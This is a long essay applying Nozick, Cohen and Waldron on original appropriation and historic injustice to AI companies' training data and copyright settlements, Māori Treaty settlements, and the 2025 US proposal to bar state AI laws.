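Every chain of transfers has to begin with someone taking what nobody owned. John Locke argued that people come to own such things by mixing their labour with them. Nozick doubts this, and asks whether pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea would make him the owner of the sea or just waste the juice. But he keeps Locke's condition that anyone who takes something must leave "enough and as good" for others.

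Read strictly, that condition seems to rule out permanent property altogether. If someone fences off the last free plot of land, they break the condition by leaving none for a latecomer. But then whoever fenced off the plot before it also broke the condition, because after that nobody else could rightfully take land. The same reasoning applies to every earlier plot, back to the first.

Nozick therefore adopts a weaker version, known as the Lockean proviso. A person may take something only if losing free use of it does not leave others worse off, or if the taker compensates them. Losing the chance to own land does not count as being made worse off in this sense, and neither does losing customers to a competitor.

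The proviso is breached when people are worse off than they would have been in some other situation, so it needs a baseline. In his examples, Nozick compares what happens when someone takes ownership of a thing with what would happen if it stayed free for everyone to use. He admits that fixing the baseline needs more investigation than he can give it. He also thinks the baseline is very low compared with what a society with private property produces, so only a catastrophe would breach the proviso.

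One such catastrophe is a drought that dries up every water hole in a desert except one. Nozick says the owner of that water hole may not charge whatever he likes, even though he did nothing to cause the drought. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it except on her own terms, because other people can still get the chemicals and would have had no drug without her.

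An AI company looks more like the researcher, because it makes a model from chips, electricity and text that other companies can also get. A copywriter who loses work to the model has lost customers to a competitor, and the proviso doesn't cover that kind of loss.

Nozick's remarks on patents are less helpful to the companies. He thinks that people who independently invent something should be free to use and sell it, and that a patent should last roughly as long as others would have needed to make the same discovery. If several laboratories are pursuing the same training method, the first to find it might be entitled to exclude the others for only a few months.

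The proviso could matter much more if AI permanently reduced the demand for human labour, as Amodei thinks it might. Nozick discusses the French socialist Charles Fourier, who argued that civilisation owed everyone a guaranteed minimum because it had taken away their freedom to gather food, graze animals and hunt. Nozick replied that it owed compensation only to people it had left worse off overall. In 1974 there were few such people, if any, since someone with no land could usually get far more from a job than from foraging.

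If wages collapsed, the group might become very large. The loss of a job would still not count, but people without jobs could complain that they are not allowed to live off the land because others own it. Nozick's own theory would then limit the rights of all owners of land and resources, including AI companies that had bought them. But the compensation would be small, because it would only have to match what people could get without private property.

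### Two farmers and a field

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen made the best-known criticism of this baseline in *Nozick on Appropriation* (1985). He found it startling that Nozick introduced the question of original ownership as an extra "bit of complexity", when the rest of the theory depends on it. Full ownership of a thing includes the right to sell it or leave it to one's children.

Cohen's objection is that Nozick considers too few alternatives. A version with invented figures has two farmers, Ann and Bob, who share an open field:

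| Who owns the field | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 |
| Ann, who hires Bob | 26 | 12 |
| Bob, who hires Ann | 12 | 26 |
| Both, sharing equally | 19 | 19 |

If Ann takes the field, Bob gets 12 instead of the 10 he would get if it stayed open, so Nozick's proviso is satisfied. Yet Bob would have had 26 if he had taken it first, and 19 if they had owned it together. Nozick needs a reason to compare Ann's ownership only with an open field. Cohen thinks Nozick just assumes that the world starts out belonging to nobody, when it might just as well start out belonging to everyone.

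If everyone owned the field jointly, Ann would need Bob's consent to plant anything. With billions of owners, nobody could do much, and anyone content with the fallback could hold out, as Samuels feared under Buchanan's unanimity rule. This is a serious practical problem for joint ownership, but it does not justify Nozick's baseline or make it fair for Ann to keep 16 of the 18 extra units that enclosing the field produced.

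Left-libertarians agree with Nozick that people own themselves and what they earn from their work, but they think everyone has an equal claim to natural resources, which no one made. In the version associated with the nineteenth-century economist Henry George, people may own land privately if they pay the public what it would rent for without buildings or other improvements. Nozick asks in passing why working on an object should earn someone the whole of it and not just the value their work added, but he dismisses George's approach and says nobody has devised a workable scheme of that kind.

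This view supports only a small public claim on AI companies. If a data centre is worth $10 billion and stands on land worth $50 million, the public is entitled to the rent on the land, plus something for the water, gas and minerals, but not to half the data centre. To justify a larger claim, a left-libertarian would have to show that human knowledge is also a kind of natural resource.

### Humanity's collective knowledge

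Sanders argues that AI comes from books, songs, computer code, research and conversations that people produced over generations, and he quotes Altman's description of training data as our "collective experience, knowledge" and "learnings of humanity". He says that when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in it, as Norwegians do with their country's oil.

Sanders also says that the companies have essentially stolen the creative work of millions of people. This does not fit well with his separate argument about a public resource. If a novelist owns her book and a company stole it, the company owes the money to her, not to the public. If the book belongs to humanity in common, the company had as much right to read it as anyone else. Sanders could say that she owns her particular words while the ideas belong to everyone, but then he needs one remedy for the words and another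 for the ideas.

The usual reply is that using ideas takes nothing from their authors. When someone burns a barrel of Norwegian oil, nobody else can burn it, but a million people can use the same proof or recipe. So a company that learns from the world's writing leaves enough and as good for everyone else, as Nozick's proviso requires.

That reply answers the comparison with oil better than it answers the novelist's case. She still has her book, but she may lose sales to machine-written novels, and she went without any fee the company might have paid to use it. Going without the fee counts as a loss only if she had a right to charge one. The companies cannot show that she had no such right by pointing out that she still has the book, because the same is true of anyone whose work people copy without permission.

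Sanders also has to explain why AI companies in particular owe something for using shared knowledge, since novelists learn from other novelists and every engineering firm uses calculus. He could answer that AI companies use far more of this knowledge than anyone else and sell a product that can replace the people who supplied it. This is a fair reason to treat them differently, though it does not establish how much they owe.

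AI models would be worthless without data, but they would be equally worthless without chips or engineers, so their dependence on data doesn't show that the public should get a large share. If a model is worth $100 billion and would be worth nothing if any one of the three were missing, the same reasoning would credit each of them with the whole $100 billion. It therefore can't justify giving the public half.

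In discussing land and minerals, Nozick also argues that believers in collective ownership, like defenders of private ownership, need a theory of how it arises. They must explain why the group living in a place has rights over its resources that outsiders lack. Sanders describes AI as built on the knowledge of humanity, but his fund would pay Americans. It would give about $1,000 a year to an American who has never published anything and nothing to a Kenyan novelist whose books helped to train a model.

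### Seven million pirated books

Courts have begun to examine how AI companies got their training data, and the most detailed account so far concerns Anthropic. In 2024 Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company. IP Update reports that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites. It had also bought printed books, removed their bindings and scanned the pages. Anthropic wanted a library of "all the books in the world", and it trained its Claude models on some of the books it collected.

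American law allows some copying without permission as fair use, depending on its purpose, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. In *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered Anthropic's training and its library of books separately. In his summary, which Sookman (2025) reproduces, Alsup held that the training was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair. He held that scanning purchased books was also fair, because Anthropic had only replaced its paper copies with more convenient ones, but that the company had no right to stock its library with pirated copies.

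Alsup called the piracy of books that a company could have bought "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company used them at once for training and then discarded them (quoted in the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). He added that he did not have to decide the case on that basis, because Anthropic had kept pirated books that it no longer intended to use for training.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works. Another judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). By April, authors and publishers had claimed 91.3% of the works. The order notes that $3,000 is four times the usual minimum award of $750, but the law allows awards from $200 to $150,000 a work, so the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion.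 The authors accepted far less partly because they might have lost at trial and received nothing. According to Silicon Canals, Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027.

The law on training itself remains unsettled. Meta won a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, in the same month as Alsup's ruling, but each decision depended on the facts of its own case, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains.

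In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time, and the AI company, Ross Intelligence, lost. Ross had trained a legal search tool with the help of 2,243 headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors write. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the court looked at the purpose of the training. Ross wanted to replace Westlaw, and it could have written its training questions from about ten million free court opinions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. Ross's tool did not generate text, so the ruling does not decide the cases about chatbots. Ross has since asked the full court to rehear the case (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*).

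The largest pending case is *The New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI, filed in December 2023. In November 2026, the news publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The US government has sided with OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, argues that the training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

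In the litigation against OpenAI and Ross, delay has favored the party with enough money to carry on while waiting for a ruling. OpenAI has been able to sell ChatGPT throughout almost three years of litigation. Ross shut down in 2021 because of the cost of being sued, five years before the appeals court ruled, which rid Westlaw of a competitor whether or not Ross's copying was fair.

### Whether paying for a wrong clears the title

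Suppose a courier steals a van for a day and uses it to win a delivery contract worth $1 million. He later returns the van and pays its owner $3,000. That may amply compensate the owner, but it doesn't settle whether the courier should keep the contract. If he could have hired a van for $100, he would probably have won the contract anyway. If there were no vans to hire, he won it only because of the theft, and the rival courier who would otherwise have got it has the best claim to it.

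Nozick's principle of rectification also requires comparing what people now hold with what they would probably have held without the injustice. The comparison is fairly favourable to Anthropic. Buying all seven million books at, say, $20 each would have cost it $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. Under Alsup's ruling, it could then have lawfully scanned them and trained on them. The company would probably have most of its present value even if it had never pirated a book.

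But buying and scanning millions of books takes time. If piracy put Anthropic six months ahead of a competitor that paid for its books, some of Anthropic's value came from the piracy, and the competitor has a better claim to that part than the authors do. The settlement gives nothing to competitors, or to authors whose books are not on the list because they did not register their copyright in time. Authors whose books are on the list gave up their claims over past copying and training, but they can still sue over the models' output and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

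Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment to authors for pirated books is fixed in dollars and equals 0.15% of the roughly $1 trillion valuation at which the company planned to go public. Nobody knows how much the books added to the company's value, so this percentage doesn't prove that the authors got too little. But if the company doubles in value before it pays the last instalment, its shareholders will have twice as much, while the authors will still get about $3,000 a book.

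So the settlement compensates particular people for the piracy, which probably now puts little of Anthropic's value in doubt. But the settlement cannot make the training itself just. If authors have a moral right to stop companies from training on their books, a ruling that training is fair use means only that the law does not protect that right.

The histories of most fortunes are harder to investigate than a list of downloaded books. Where nobody can trace who wronged whom, Nozick suggests that a society might use a rough rule. If the worst-off people are the most likely to be victims of past injustice or their descendants, the rule might be to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. He suspects that this rule is implausible, and he rejects "socialism as the punishment for our sins". But he concedes that past injustices might be so great that correcting them would require a more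 extensive state for a while. Until someone has worked out what rectification requires in a given society, he says, nobody can use his theory to "condemn any particular scheme of transfer payments" unless the scheme clearly could not be justified as rectification.

An AI shareholder therefore cannot simply cite Nozick against Sanders's levy. She would have to show that no past injustice could justify it, which is difficult when the courts are still deciding whether her company was allowed to use its training data. But the levy is poorly designed as a remedy for past wrongs, because it would take half of a company's stock whether the company had pirated every book it used or paid for every one.

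## Māori land and the claim that old injustices can lapse

Under Nozick's principle of rectification, a stolen holding remains stolen until someone puts the theft right. Waldron, a New Zealander, argued in a 1992 article, *Superseding Historic Injustice*, that if circumstances change enough, a distribution of land that began in injustice can become just even though nobody has returned anything. He calls this supersession. He had in mind the land that British settlers acquired from Māori, the indigenous people of New Zealand.

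### What the Crown took and what it has returned

In 1840 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. According to Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, the chiefs ceded sovereignty and gave the Crown the first right to buy their land, and in return the Crown promised to protect their property, authority and way of life.

Māori lost most of their land anyway. In the North Island, resistance to settlement led to several years of war, after which the Crown confiscated large areas. In the South Island, the Crown bought 34 million acres, more than half the country, from the Ngāi Tahu tribe for just over £14,750, or about a tenth of a penny an acre. Ngāi Tahu kept 35,000 acres, roughly one for every thousand it gave up. In 1991 the Waitangi Tribunal, which the government had set up in 1975 to examine such grievances, found that the Crown had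 acted unconscionably and had repeatedly breached the Treaty.

The New Zealand government, still called the Crown in these negotiations, now settles claims about what it did before 21 September 1992. Ngāi Tahu's settlement became law in 1998. By March 2025 the Crown had signed 101 settlements, about two-thirds of the expected total, according to the *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025) of Te Tari Whakatau, the office that negotiates them. Ngāpuhi, the largest tribe, is still far from a settlement. One Ngāpuhi group did not agree terms for negotiating until December 2025, according to Te Tari Whakatau's *12-Month Progress Report* (2026).

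A settlement usually combines money with a little land. The Whakatōhea tribe negotiated for three decades and received NZ$100 million, 33 culturally significant sites and 5,000 hectares of sea for aquaculture, according to Inside Government's *Crown and Whakatōhea iwi settle three decades of negotiations*. The National Party's *Crown settles with Ngāti Ruapani mai Waikaremoana* describes a settlement that includes $24 million and adds about 12,000 hectares to Te Urewera, a former national park. The Crown uses property it owns and no longer needs, so settlements do not require farmers to give up their farms.

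### A drought among the waterholes

Waldron's main example resembles Nozick's desert with one remaining water hole, but Waldron is interested in what the drought does to a thief's position.

In a hypothetical case, several groups live on a plain, each with its own waterhole. There is enough water for everyone, and each group is entitled to keep the others out. One year every waterhole in the east dries up except the one belonging to group G. G must now let its neighbours drink there, and may have to ration its own use, even though it acquired the waterhole properly.

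In a second version, the neighbouring group, F, greedily forces its way into G's waterhole while water is still plentiful, and will not let G use F's waterhole in return. This is unjust, and F ought to leave. Then the drought comes and F's own waterhole dries up. If F had stayed at home until then, G would have had to let it in. So F is now entitled to be there, and its presence is no longer unjust.

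The reasoning is that if scarcity affects what an owner may exclude others from, it must also affect what counts as a wrongful intrusion. Someone who rejects this has to say that G may let F die of thirst because F arrived before water became scarce.

Waldron adds a harder version, in which F needs G's water only because F invaded. F could have walked to another waterhole in the west from its old home, but the journey from G's waterhole is too long. Even if the invaders deserve no help, their infant children did nothing wrong, and many of them would die on the way. So the changed circumstances that make an injustice lapse can include the results of that injustice.

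New Zealand's population has grown about twentyfold since 1840. Farming, roads and cities have transformed what the land can produce, and millions of people of European descent have nowhere else to go. Waldron therefore rejects what he calls reversion, in which land titles would return to the tribes, who would set the terms on which everyone else used the land. He accepts that Māori are owed apologies and at least symbolic compensation.

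The waterhole example is convincing about survival, but it proves less about ownership. Suppose G's waterhole yields 100 litres a day and each group needs 40 to live. F's thirst entitles it to 40 litres, but not to half of the remaining 20, or to stay if rain refills its own waterhole. Similarly, a family in Auckland needs somewhere to live, but a company does not need a 50,000-acre sheep station for that purpose. Patton argues in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession* that Waldron has shown only that an unjust distribution may become just in limited circumstances, and that it is not clear that Australia meets them. In a 2022 reply to critics, Waldron said that the lapse of an injustice is a matter of degree.

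### Building a life on disputed land

Another argument for leaving land with its present holders is that people have built houses, farms and families on it in the belief that they would keep it. This argument does not depend on scarcity. Waldron lists such settled expectations as one more way in which circumstances can change, but they protect different people from those favoured by an argument from need. Suppose a farmer has inherited 20,000 acres and a couple rent a flat in town. The couple's need might even give them a claim to some of the farmer's land, but an argument from expectations favours the farmer because the couple never had any land to plan around.

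Waldron draws on the philosopher David Hume's observation that people grow fond of what they have long had and easily do without what they never had. Over several generations, settlers become attached to the land. A family that lost it has to find another way to live, so the land gradually stops being the centre of its life. Waldron thinks justice should take account of both changes. He adds that someone may campaign for years to get land back without having the attachment Hume describes, which comes from living with a thing and using it.

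This view is hard on people whose attachment faded only because someone kept them off their land. It may also misdescribe that attachment. Harrison (2021) notes in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* that particular land is part of what makes many indigenous groups who they are. A person who moves to the city for work does not necessarily lose that connection.

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the classic case for protecting expectations. He thought that losing property hurts because it upsets people's plans, and that only law lets them plan far ahead. Without law, a hunter cannot count on keeping the deer he has killed. In a passage that Waldron quotes, Bentham wrote that "hardship depends upon disappointment; disappointment upon expectation", and that expectation depends on the known rules of law. The passage comes from his proposal that the state take the estates of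 people who die without close relatives. He reasoned that distant cousins do not expect to inherit, so taking the money would disappoint nobody.

Loewe (2024), in *Compensation and Overcoming of Historical Injustice*, thinks Waldron gives too little attention to this kind of argument, which would strengthen Waldron's case. In Loewe's view, citizens' expectations are legitimate when they have formed over a long history and the state has endorsed them through its institutions. For example, someone who checks the land register, pays the full price and receives a state-guaranteed title has done everything a careful buyer can do. Loewe argues that such expectations count heavily against returning territory, and he favours compensation based on how past injustice affects people today.

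But the Crown created expectations on both sides. In 1840 it officially assured Māori that it would protect their property. If state backing gives an expectation its moral weight, the Māori expectation has it too, and it came first. The Crown broke that promise and then gave settlers titles to the same land. Those titles may give the settlers' descendants a claim against the Crown, but they do not cancel the promise to Māori.

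Waldron warns that if the law wrongly supports an unjust possession at the start, it may later have to keep supporting it. He concludes that governments should be especially careful about which possessions they support in the first place.

### Returning the land and paying for the wrong

Harrison accepts that changed circumstances can defeat a claim to get land back, but he denies that they defeat every other claim. He distinguishes three kinds of redress:

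- Compensation is anything that offsets a loss, whoever pays it. An insurer compensates a homeowner after a flood without having done anything wrong.
- Reparation has to come from the wrongdoer and go to whoever the wrong injured. It may include an apology as well as money.
- Restitution is the return of the thing itself.

*Supersession-Proof Reparations* (Lambrecht, 2025) uses a stolen bicycle to distinguish restitution from other amends. A thief who keeps the bicycle for a month owes its owner the bicycle and a month of bus fares. If he wrecks it, restitution is impossible, but he still owes the owner money and an apology.

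Harrison retells the waterhole story with explorers who crash on a small planet. Group B takes some of group A's supplies although it has plenty of its own. Generations later, B's supplies disappear, and A has just enough left to keep both groups alive. If B had to hand anything back, innocent people would die, so A cannot demand it. But Harrison thinks B still owes A reparation for taking what it did not need, even if a third group made up A's entire loss. B may be too poor to pay for now, but it can apologise, and it still owes reparation just as a debtor who is short of money still owes the debt.

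Applied to land, this means the present occupiers might stay but pay for their past use of it, apologise and restore some self-government. New Zealand's settlements roughly follow that pattern. For Ngāti Hāua, the Crown acknowledged its breaches of the Treaty, returned 64 sites, paid $19 million and pardoned two men it had tried under martial law in 1846, according to Inside Government's *Crown and Ngāti Hāua end negotiations*.

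The argument from expectations is also much weaker against monetary redress than against eviction. *The Estimates of Appropriations 2025/26* (New Zealand Government, 2025) provides $1.4 billion for settlements over four years, including interest. That is $350 million a year, or about $65 for each New Zealander. Nobody has to leave home, and an extra $65 a year in tax would disrupt few people's plans. But Māori pay those taxes too, so they fund part of their own redress.

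Waldron's position has moved closer to Harrison's. In 2004 he treated compensation for the original wrong as a separate question and endorsed only symbolic payments. He now holds that claims to material compensation for that wrong do not lapse, and that an unpaid claim grows like a debt with interest.

This concession could allow very large claims. Suppose the Crown underpaid a tribe by £100,000 in 1850. At 3% interest the debt would now be about £18 million, and at 5% about £536 million. A claim of that size could exceed the value of the land, and paying it might take as much from the present occupiers as returning the land would. The philosophers Lukas Meyer and Timothy Waligore object that Waldron's position on compensation supports many more claims about the past than he realises, which is hard to reconcile with his view that justice should focus on present people and their needs. As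 Lambrecht notes, they distinguish full supersession from partial supersession, in which present needs can reduce an old claim without eliminating it. Partial supersession seems a better description of what the waterhole example supports.

Lambrecht accepts Harrison's distinction but thinks Harrison bases reparation on the wrong thing. Harrison holds that people can claim reparation only if the wrong injured them, which usually means that it left them worse off than they would otherwise have been. But if the Crown had dealt fairly with Ngāi Tahu in the 1840s, different people would have met and had children, and a woman born in 1990 would almost certainly not exist. She therefore cannot say that the purchase made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Even without it, tracing a particular person's losses to a sale six generations ago would be very difficult.

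Lambrecht would base the claim on the wrong itself, whether or not it left anyone worse off. A man who sleeps in a stranger's bed while the owner is away wrongs the owner, even if he does no damage and nobody finds out. One still has to explain how cheating a woman's ancestors wrongs her. A possible answer is that the Crown wrongs each new generation by refusing to make amends. Lambrecht acknowledges that his approach also leaves open how much the Crown owes.

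The difficulty may be smaller when a tribe makes the claim, since Ngāi Tahu existed in 1840 and still does. Waldron doubts that this resolves it, because tribes have changed their character and many descendants of their members now have little to do with them. According to Truccone's *Legacies of Historical Injustice* (2024), David Heyd goes further and argues that appealing to groups cannot avoid the non-identity problem.

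### Whether the injustice has ended

An injustice can lapse only if it has stopped. The philosopher Esme Murdock argues that settler colonialism has not stopped, and that Waldron's approach relegates both the injustice and Indigenous nations to an irrecoverable past. Murdock is particularly concerned with sovereignty. Population growth may explain why Māori and settlers' descendants must share the land, but it does not explain why a parliament that the settlers founded should decide how.

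Murdock's objection does not refute the waterhole argument, since Waldron never claimed that a wrong can lapse while someone is still committing it. But it means that, besides pointing to cities and a larger population, a defender of existing holdings has to show that the government has stopped doing what it did in the nineteenth century.

New Zealand has a mixed record of keeping its recent promises. In 2024 the government published its first overall review of how well 26 public agencies were carrying out Treaty settlements. The agencies had completed 44% of their 14,637 commitments and were on track with another 33% (Te Ao Māori News, *New report reveals more than 2500 Treaty settlements not yet triggered*, 2024). Another 18% were not yet due, and 5%, or about 730, had run into problems. An agency that breaks a settlement promise commits a new wrong, which changes since 1840 do not excuse.

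### The reward for holding out

If an injustice can lapse, wrongdoers have a reason to hold on to what they took until it does. Waldron takes up this objection when discussing Israeli settlements in the territories that Israel occupied in 1967. He assumes that establishing the settlements was unjust, and considers this undeniable.

He replies that the possibility of supersession gives nobody a reason to tolerate an injustice now. If the settlements are unjust, Israel should stop building them and dismantle the existing ones. The possibility that they will one day become just is "not even the scintilla of a reason" for leaving them alone. If anything, it makes stopping them more urgent, because the victims can foresee losing their claim and may despair.

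He also argues that people should not reject supersession simply to discourage land-grabbing. In his view, once circumstances have changed, the people living on the land have a just claim to stay, and denying it to deter others would be like hanging an innocent man to frighten criminals. He thinks justice requires us to accept any incentive this leaves for wrongdoers.

In 2004, Waldron doubted that the Israeli settlements were on course to become just. White New Zealanders cannot return to Britain in their millions, but every settlement was within a day's walk of Israel, which would take the settlers back. He allowed that circumstances might change, and even accepted that justice would have to respond if one population expelled another and the expelled people had no realistic prospect of return.

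The comparison with hanging is persuasive when redress would drive a family from its only home, but much weaker when the family would only have to pay. Suppose a man seizes land that earns $10,000 a year and holds it for 50 years, by which time his grandchildren have nowhere else to live. If every claim lapses, the family keeps $500,000 that it would not otherwise have had. If it has to hand over that income, it can stay on the land but has gained nothing from the delay. This punishes no innocent person, provided that the payment takes only what the family gained and leaves it enough to live on. Separating reparation (handing over the income) from restitution (returning the land) therefore removes much of the incentive that Waldron thought had to be accepted.

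Claimants can also have reasons to wait. The first tribes to settle in New Zealand risked seeing later ones get better terms, so without protection each might sensibly have let the others go first. Waikato-Tainui, which settled in 1995, and Ngāi Tahu therefore have clauses that keep the real value of their settlements at 17% and 16.1% of all settlement spending, respectively. One adjustment gave them $101.5 million and $96.5 million, according to Inside Government's *Waikato-Tainui and Ngāi Tahu receive Treaty settlement adjustment*.

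The Crown also limits what can change during the wait. Te Tari Whakatau explains that the Crown keeps surplus property available for settlements and sells what is left on the open market only after the relevant settlements are agreed. If the Crown sold a site during the negotiations, the buyer would soon have their own expectations about the land.

### When expectations deserve weight

Expectations deserve most weight when the holder acted in good faith. A settler's great-grandchild who grew up on a farm and had no reason to question the title easily meets this condition, but an official who arranged the purchase and knew how little the Crown was paying does not. Legal support is not always enough to give expectations weight. American slaveholders in 1860 had planned their lives around the law, but few people now think this gave them any claim against abolition.

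It also matters whether the holder knew that someone else claimed the land. A buyer who knows that a tribe may win back a farm will pay less for it, so the lower price already compensates the buyer for that risk. A buyer who paid full price before anyone could have known of the claim has a much stronger complaint. The Crown cannot claim ignorance of the South Island purchases, because it was the buyer.

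Finally, expectations count for more when people have relied on them in ways that are hard to undo. Waldron's ancestors grew apricots and peaches beside the Clutha River. Fruit trees take years to bear, and money does not fully replace an orchard that a family planted. An investor who holds land only for its return can take the market price and buy something else.

Even a holder who meets all these conditions may not need to keep everything. Suppose a sheep farmer has 20 years left on a lease of Crown land. The Crown could transfer ownership to the tribe now, subject to that lease. The tribe would collect the rent and get the land back in 20 years, and the farmer would keep everything the lease promised.

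## The proposed ban on US state AI laws, 2025

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to bar states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The ban would have let AI companies make long-term plans with less risk that state rules would change.

Supporters called this a moratorium and later a "temporary pause", but it would have paused only state rules, and companies could have kept training and selling more capable models. Proposals to slow AI development would do the opposite, holding companies back while governments work on the rules. Both are deferrals, but they favour different people. After ten years without state rules, the companies would probably be much richer, and millions of customers would have come to rely on products that a new rule might restrict.

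### A clause in the budget bill

The proposed ban was a short clause in a 1,038-page budget bill. The Transparency Coalition, which opposed the ban, reproduces the text in its *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). The clause would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The definition of such systems was broad enough to include statistical software that produces a credit score.

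The ban would have exempted state laws meant to make AI easier to use, provisions that carry criminal penalties, and general laws that treat AI like other systems with comparable functions. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the ban would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. In the Senate, a budget bill needs only a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule bars provisions that don't mainly concern the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal broadband grants. A state that took the money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws.

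Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed about which money the condition covered. Cruz's office said that it applied only to $500 million in new funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025). Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, argued that it covered the whole $42.45 billion broadband programme, because the states had not yet passed their grants on to the companies that would build the networks.

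Utah, for example, already had AI laws and a broadband allocation of $317 million. An equal share of the new money would have been $10 million. If Cruz was right, Utah could have refused the pause and missed out on only about $10 million it had never had. If Cantwell was right, refusing would have lost Utah the $317 million it was counting on. Cruz's committee called the pause voluntary, which is a fair description only in the first case.

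Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the ban would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy, and she negotiated a compromise with Cruz. The text, which her office published as *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, cut the ban to five years. It also protected the common law and general laws on matters such as child safety and deceptive practices, as long as they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. States that declined the new money could still enforce their AI laws. But a state that took any of it and then enforced an AI law could apparently lose its other broadband grants too.

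The deal collapsed within days, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed the proposal. The tally exaggerates the opposition among senators. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the ban, so Cruz himself must have voted to remove it.

### From a ban to a federal standard

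Republicans proposed another temporary moratorium in a September 2025 House bill, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act*, and party leaders were promoting similar language in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

In December, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and, as far as federal law allowed, deny the states that had them some of their leftover broadband money. The order presented these steps as a stopgap until Congress adopted a national standard.

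An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has contested each federal attempt to override state AI laws since the order.

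Congress meanwhile moved from blocking state laws towards replacing some of them. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill in June 2026 and introduced a narrower one, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | Federal rules in their place |
|---|---|---|
| House clause, May 2025 | Most laws regulating AI, for ten years | None |
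| Senate compromise, June 2025 | Fewer laws, for five years, in states that take the money | None |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Published safety frameworks, audits twice a year and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on the catastrophic risks that the bill covers | Safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports |

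According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), senators were also negotiating a bill that would override state laws, require AI companies to take reasonable care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Congress has passed none of these proposals. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on that House bill since the day it was introduced and sent to two committees. The bill will lapse in early January 2027, as will Sanders's levy.

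### The law that would remain

Under the House clause, AI companies would still have had to obey federal law, state criminal law and their contracts. Their own safety policies would have stayed in place as long as they chose to keep them. It is less clear whether people could still have sued under tort law, which covers injuries, or under state consumer-protection law.

The proposed ban spared general laws only if they treated AI like other systems with comparable functions. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned opponents' memo on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, argued that AI mostly replaces people, so there are no comparable systems. On this reading, a family could not sue over a medical program's fatal misdiagnosis.

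The memo overstates its case when it claims that someone could set a self-driving car to do 90 miles an hour in a school zone and be immune from speeding laws. A court might well have decided that ordinary cruise control was comparable and that speeding laws still applied. But the ban's scope was uncertain, and the law firm DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) also found its effect on private lawsuits unclear.

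Even if these lawsuits had survived, the injured person would have borne the loss first and recovered it only by winning in court. The memo cites a lawsuit in which the estates of two patients accuse UnitedHealth of using AI that wrongly denied claims and overrode doctors' recommendations. The estates sued in November 2023, after the patients had gone without the recommended care.

Smaller losses may never reach a court. Suppose an insurer's software wrongly refuses $300 to each of 10,000 customers. They lose $3 million in total. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $300, though a class action might recover some of the money. Now suppose a state requires a yearly test that costs the insurer $500,000 and catches half the errors. Blocking that rule saves the insurer $500,000 and lets it keep $1.5 million that it owes its customers.

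But if the test cost $5 million, the rule would be a poor way to recover $1.5 million, and the insurer would probably pass much of the cost on in higher premiums. So even people who care only about the customers need to know what compliance costs.

### Fifty sets of rules

The ban's supporters thought those costs would be high, because every state could write its own rules. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio told Fortune (2025). According to DLA Piper, Representative Laurel Lee argued that big companies might cope with differing state rules but small, innovative ones could not.

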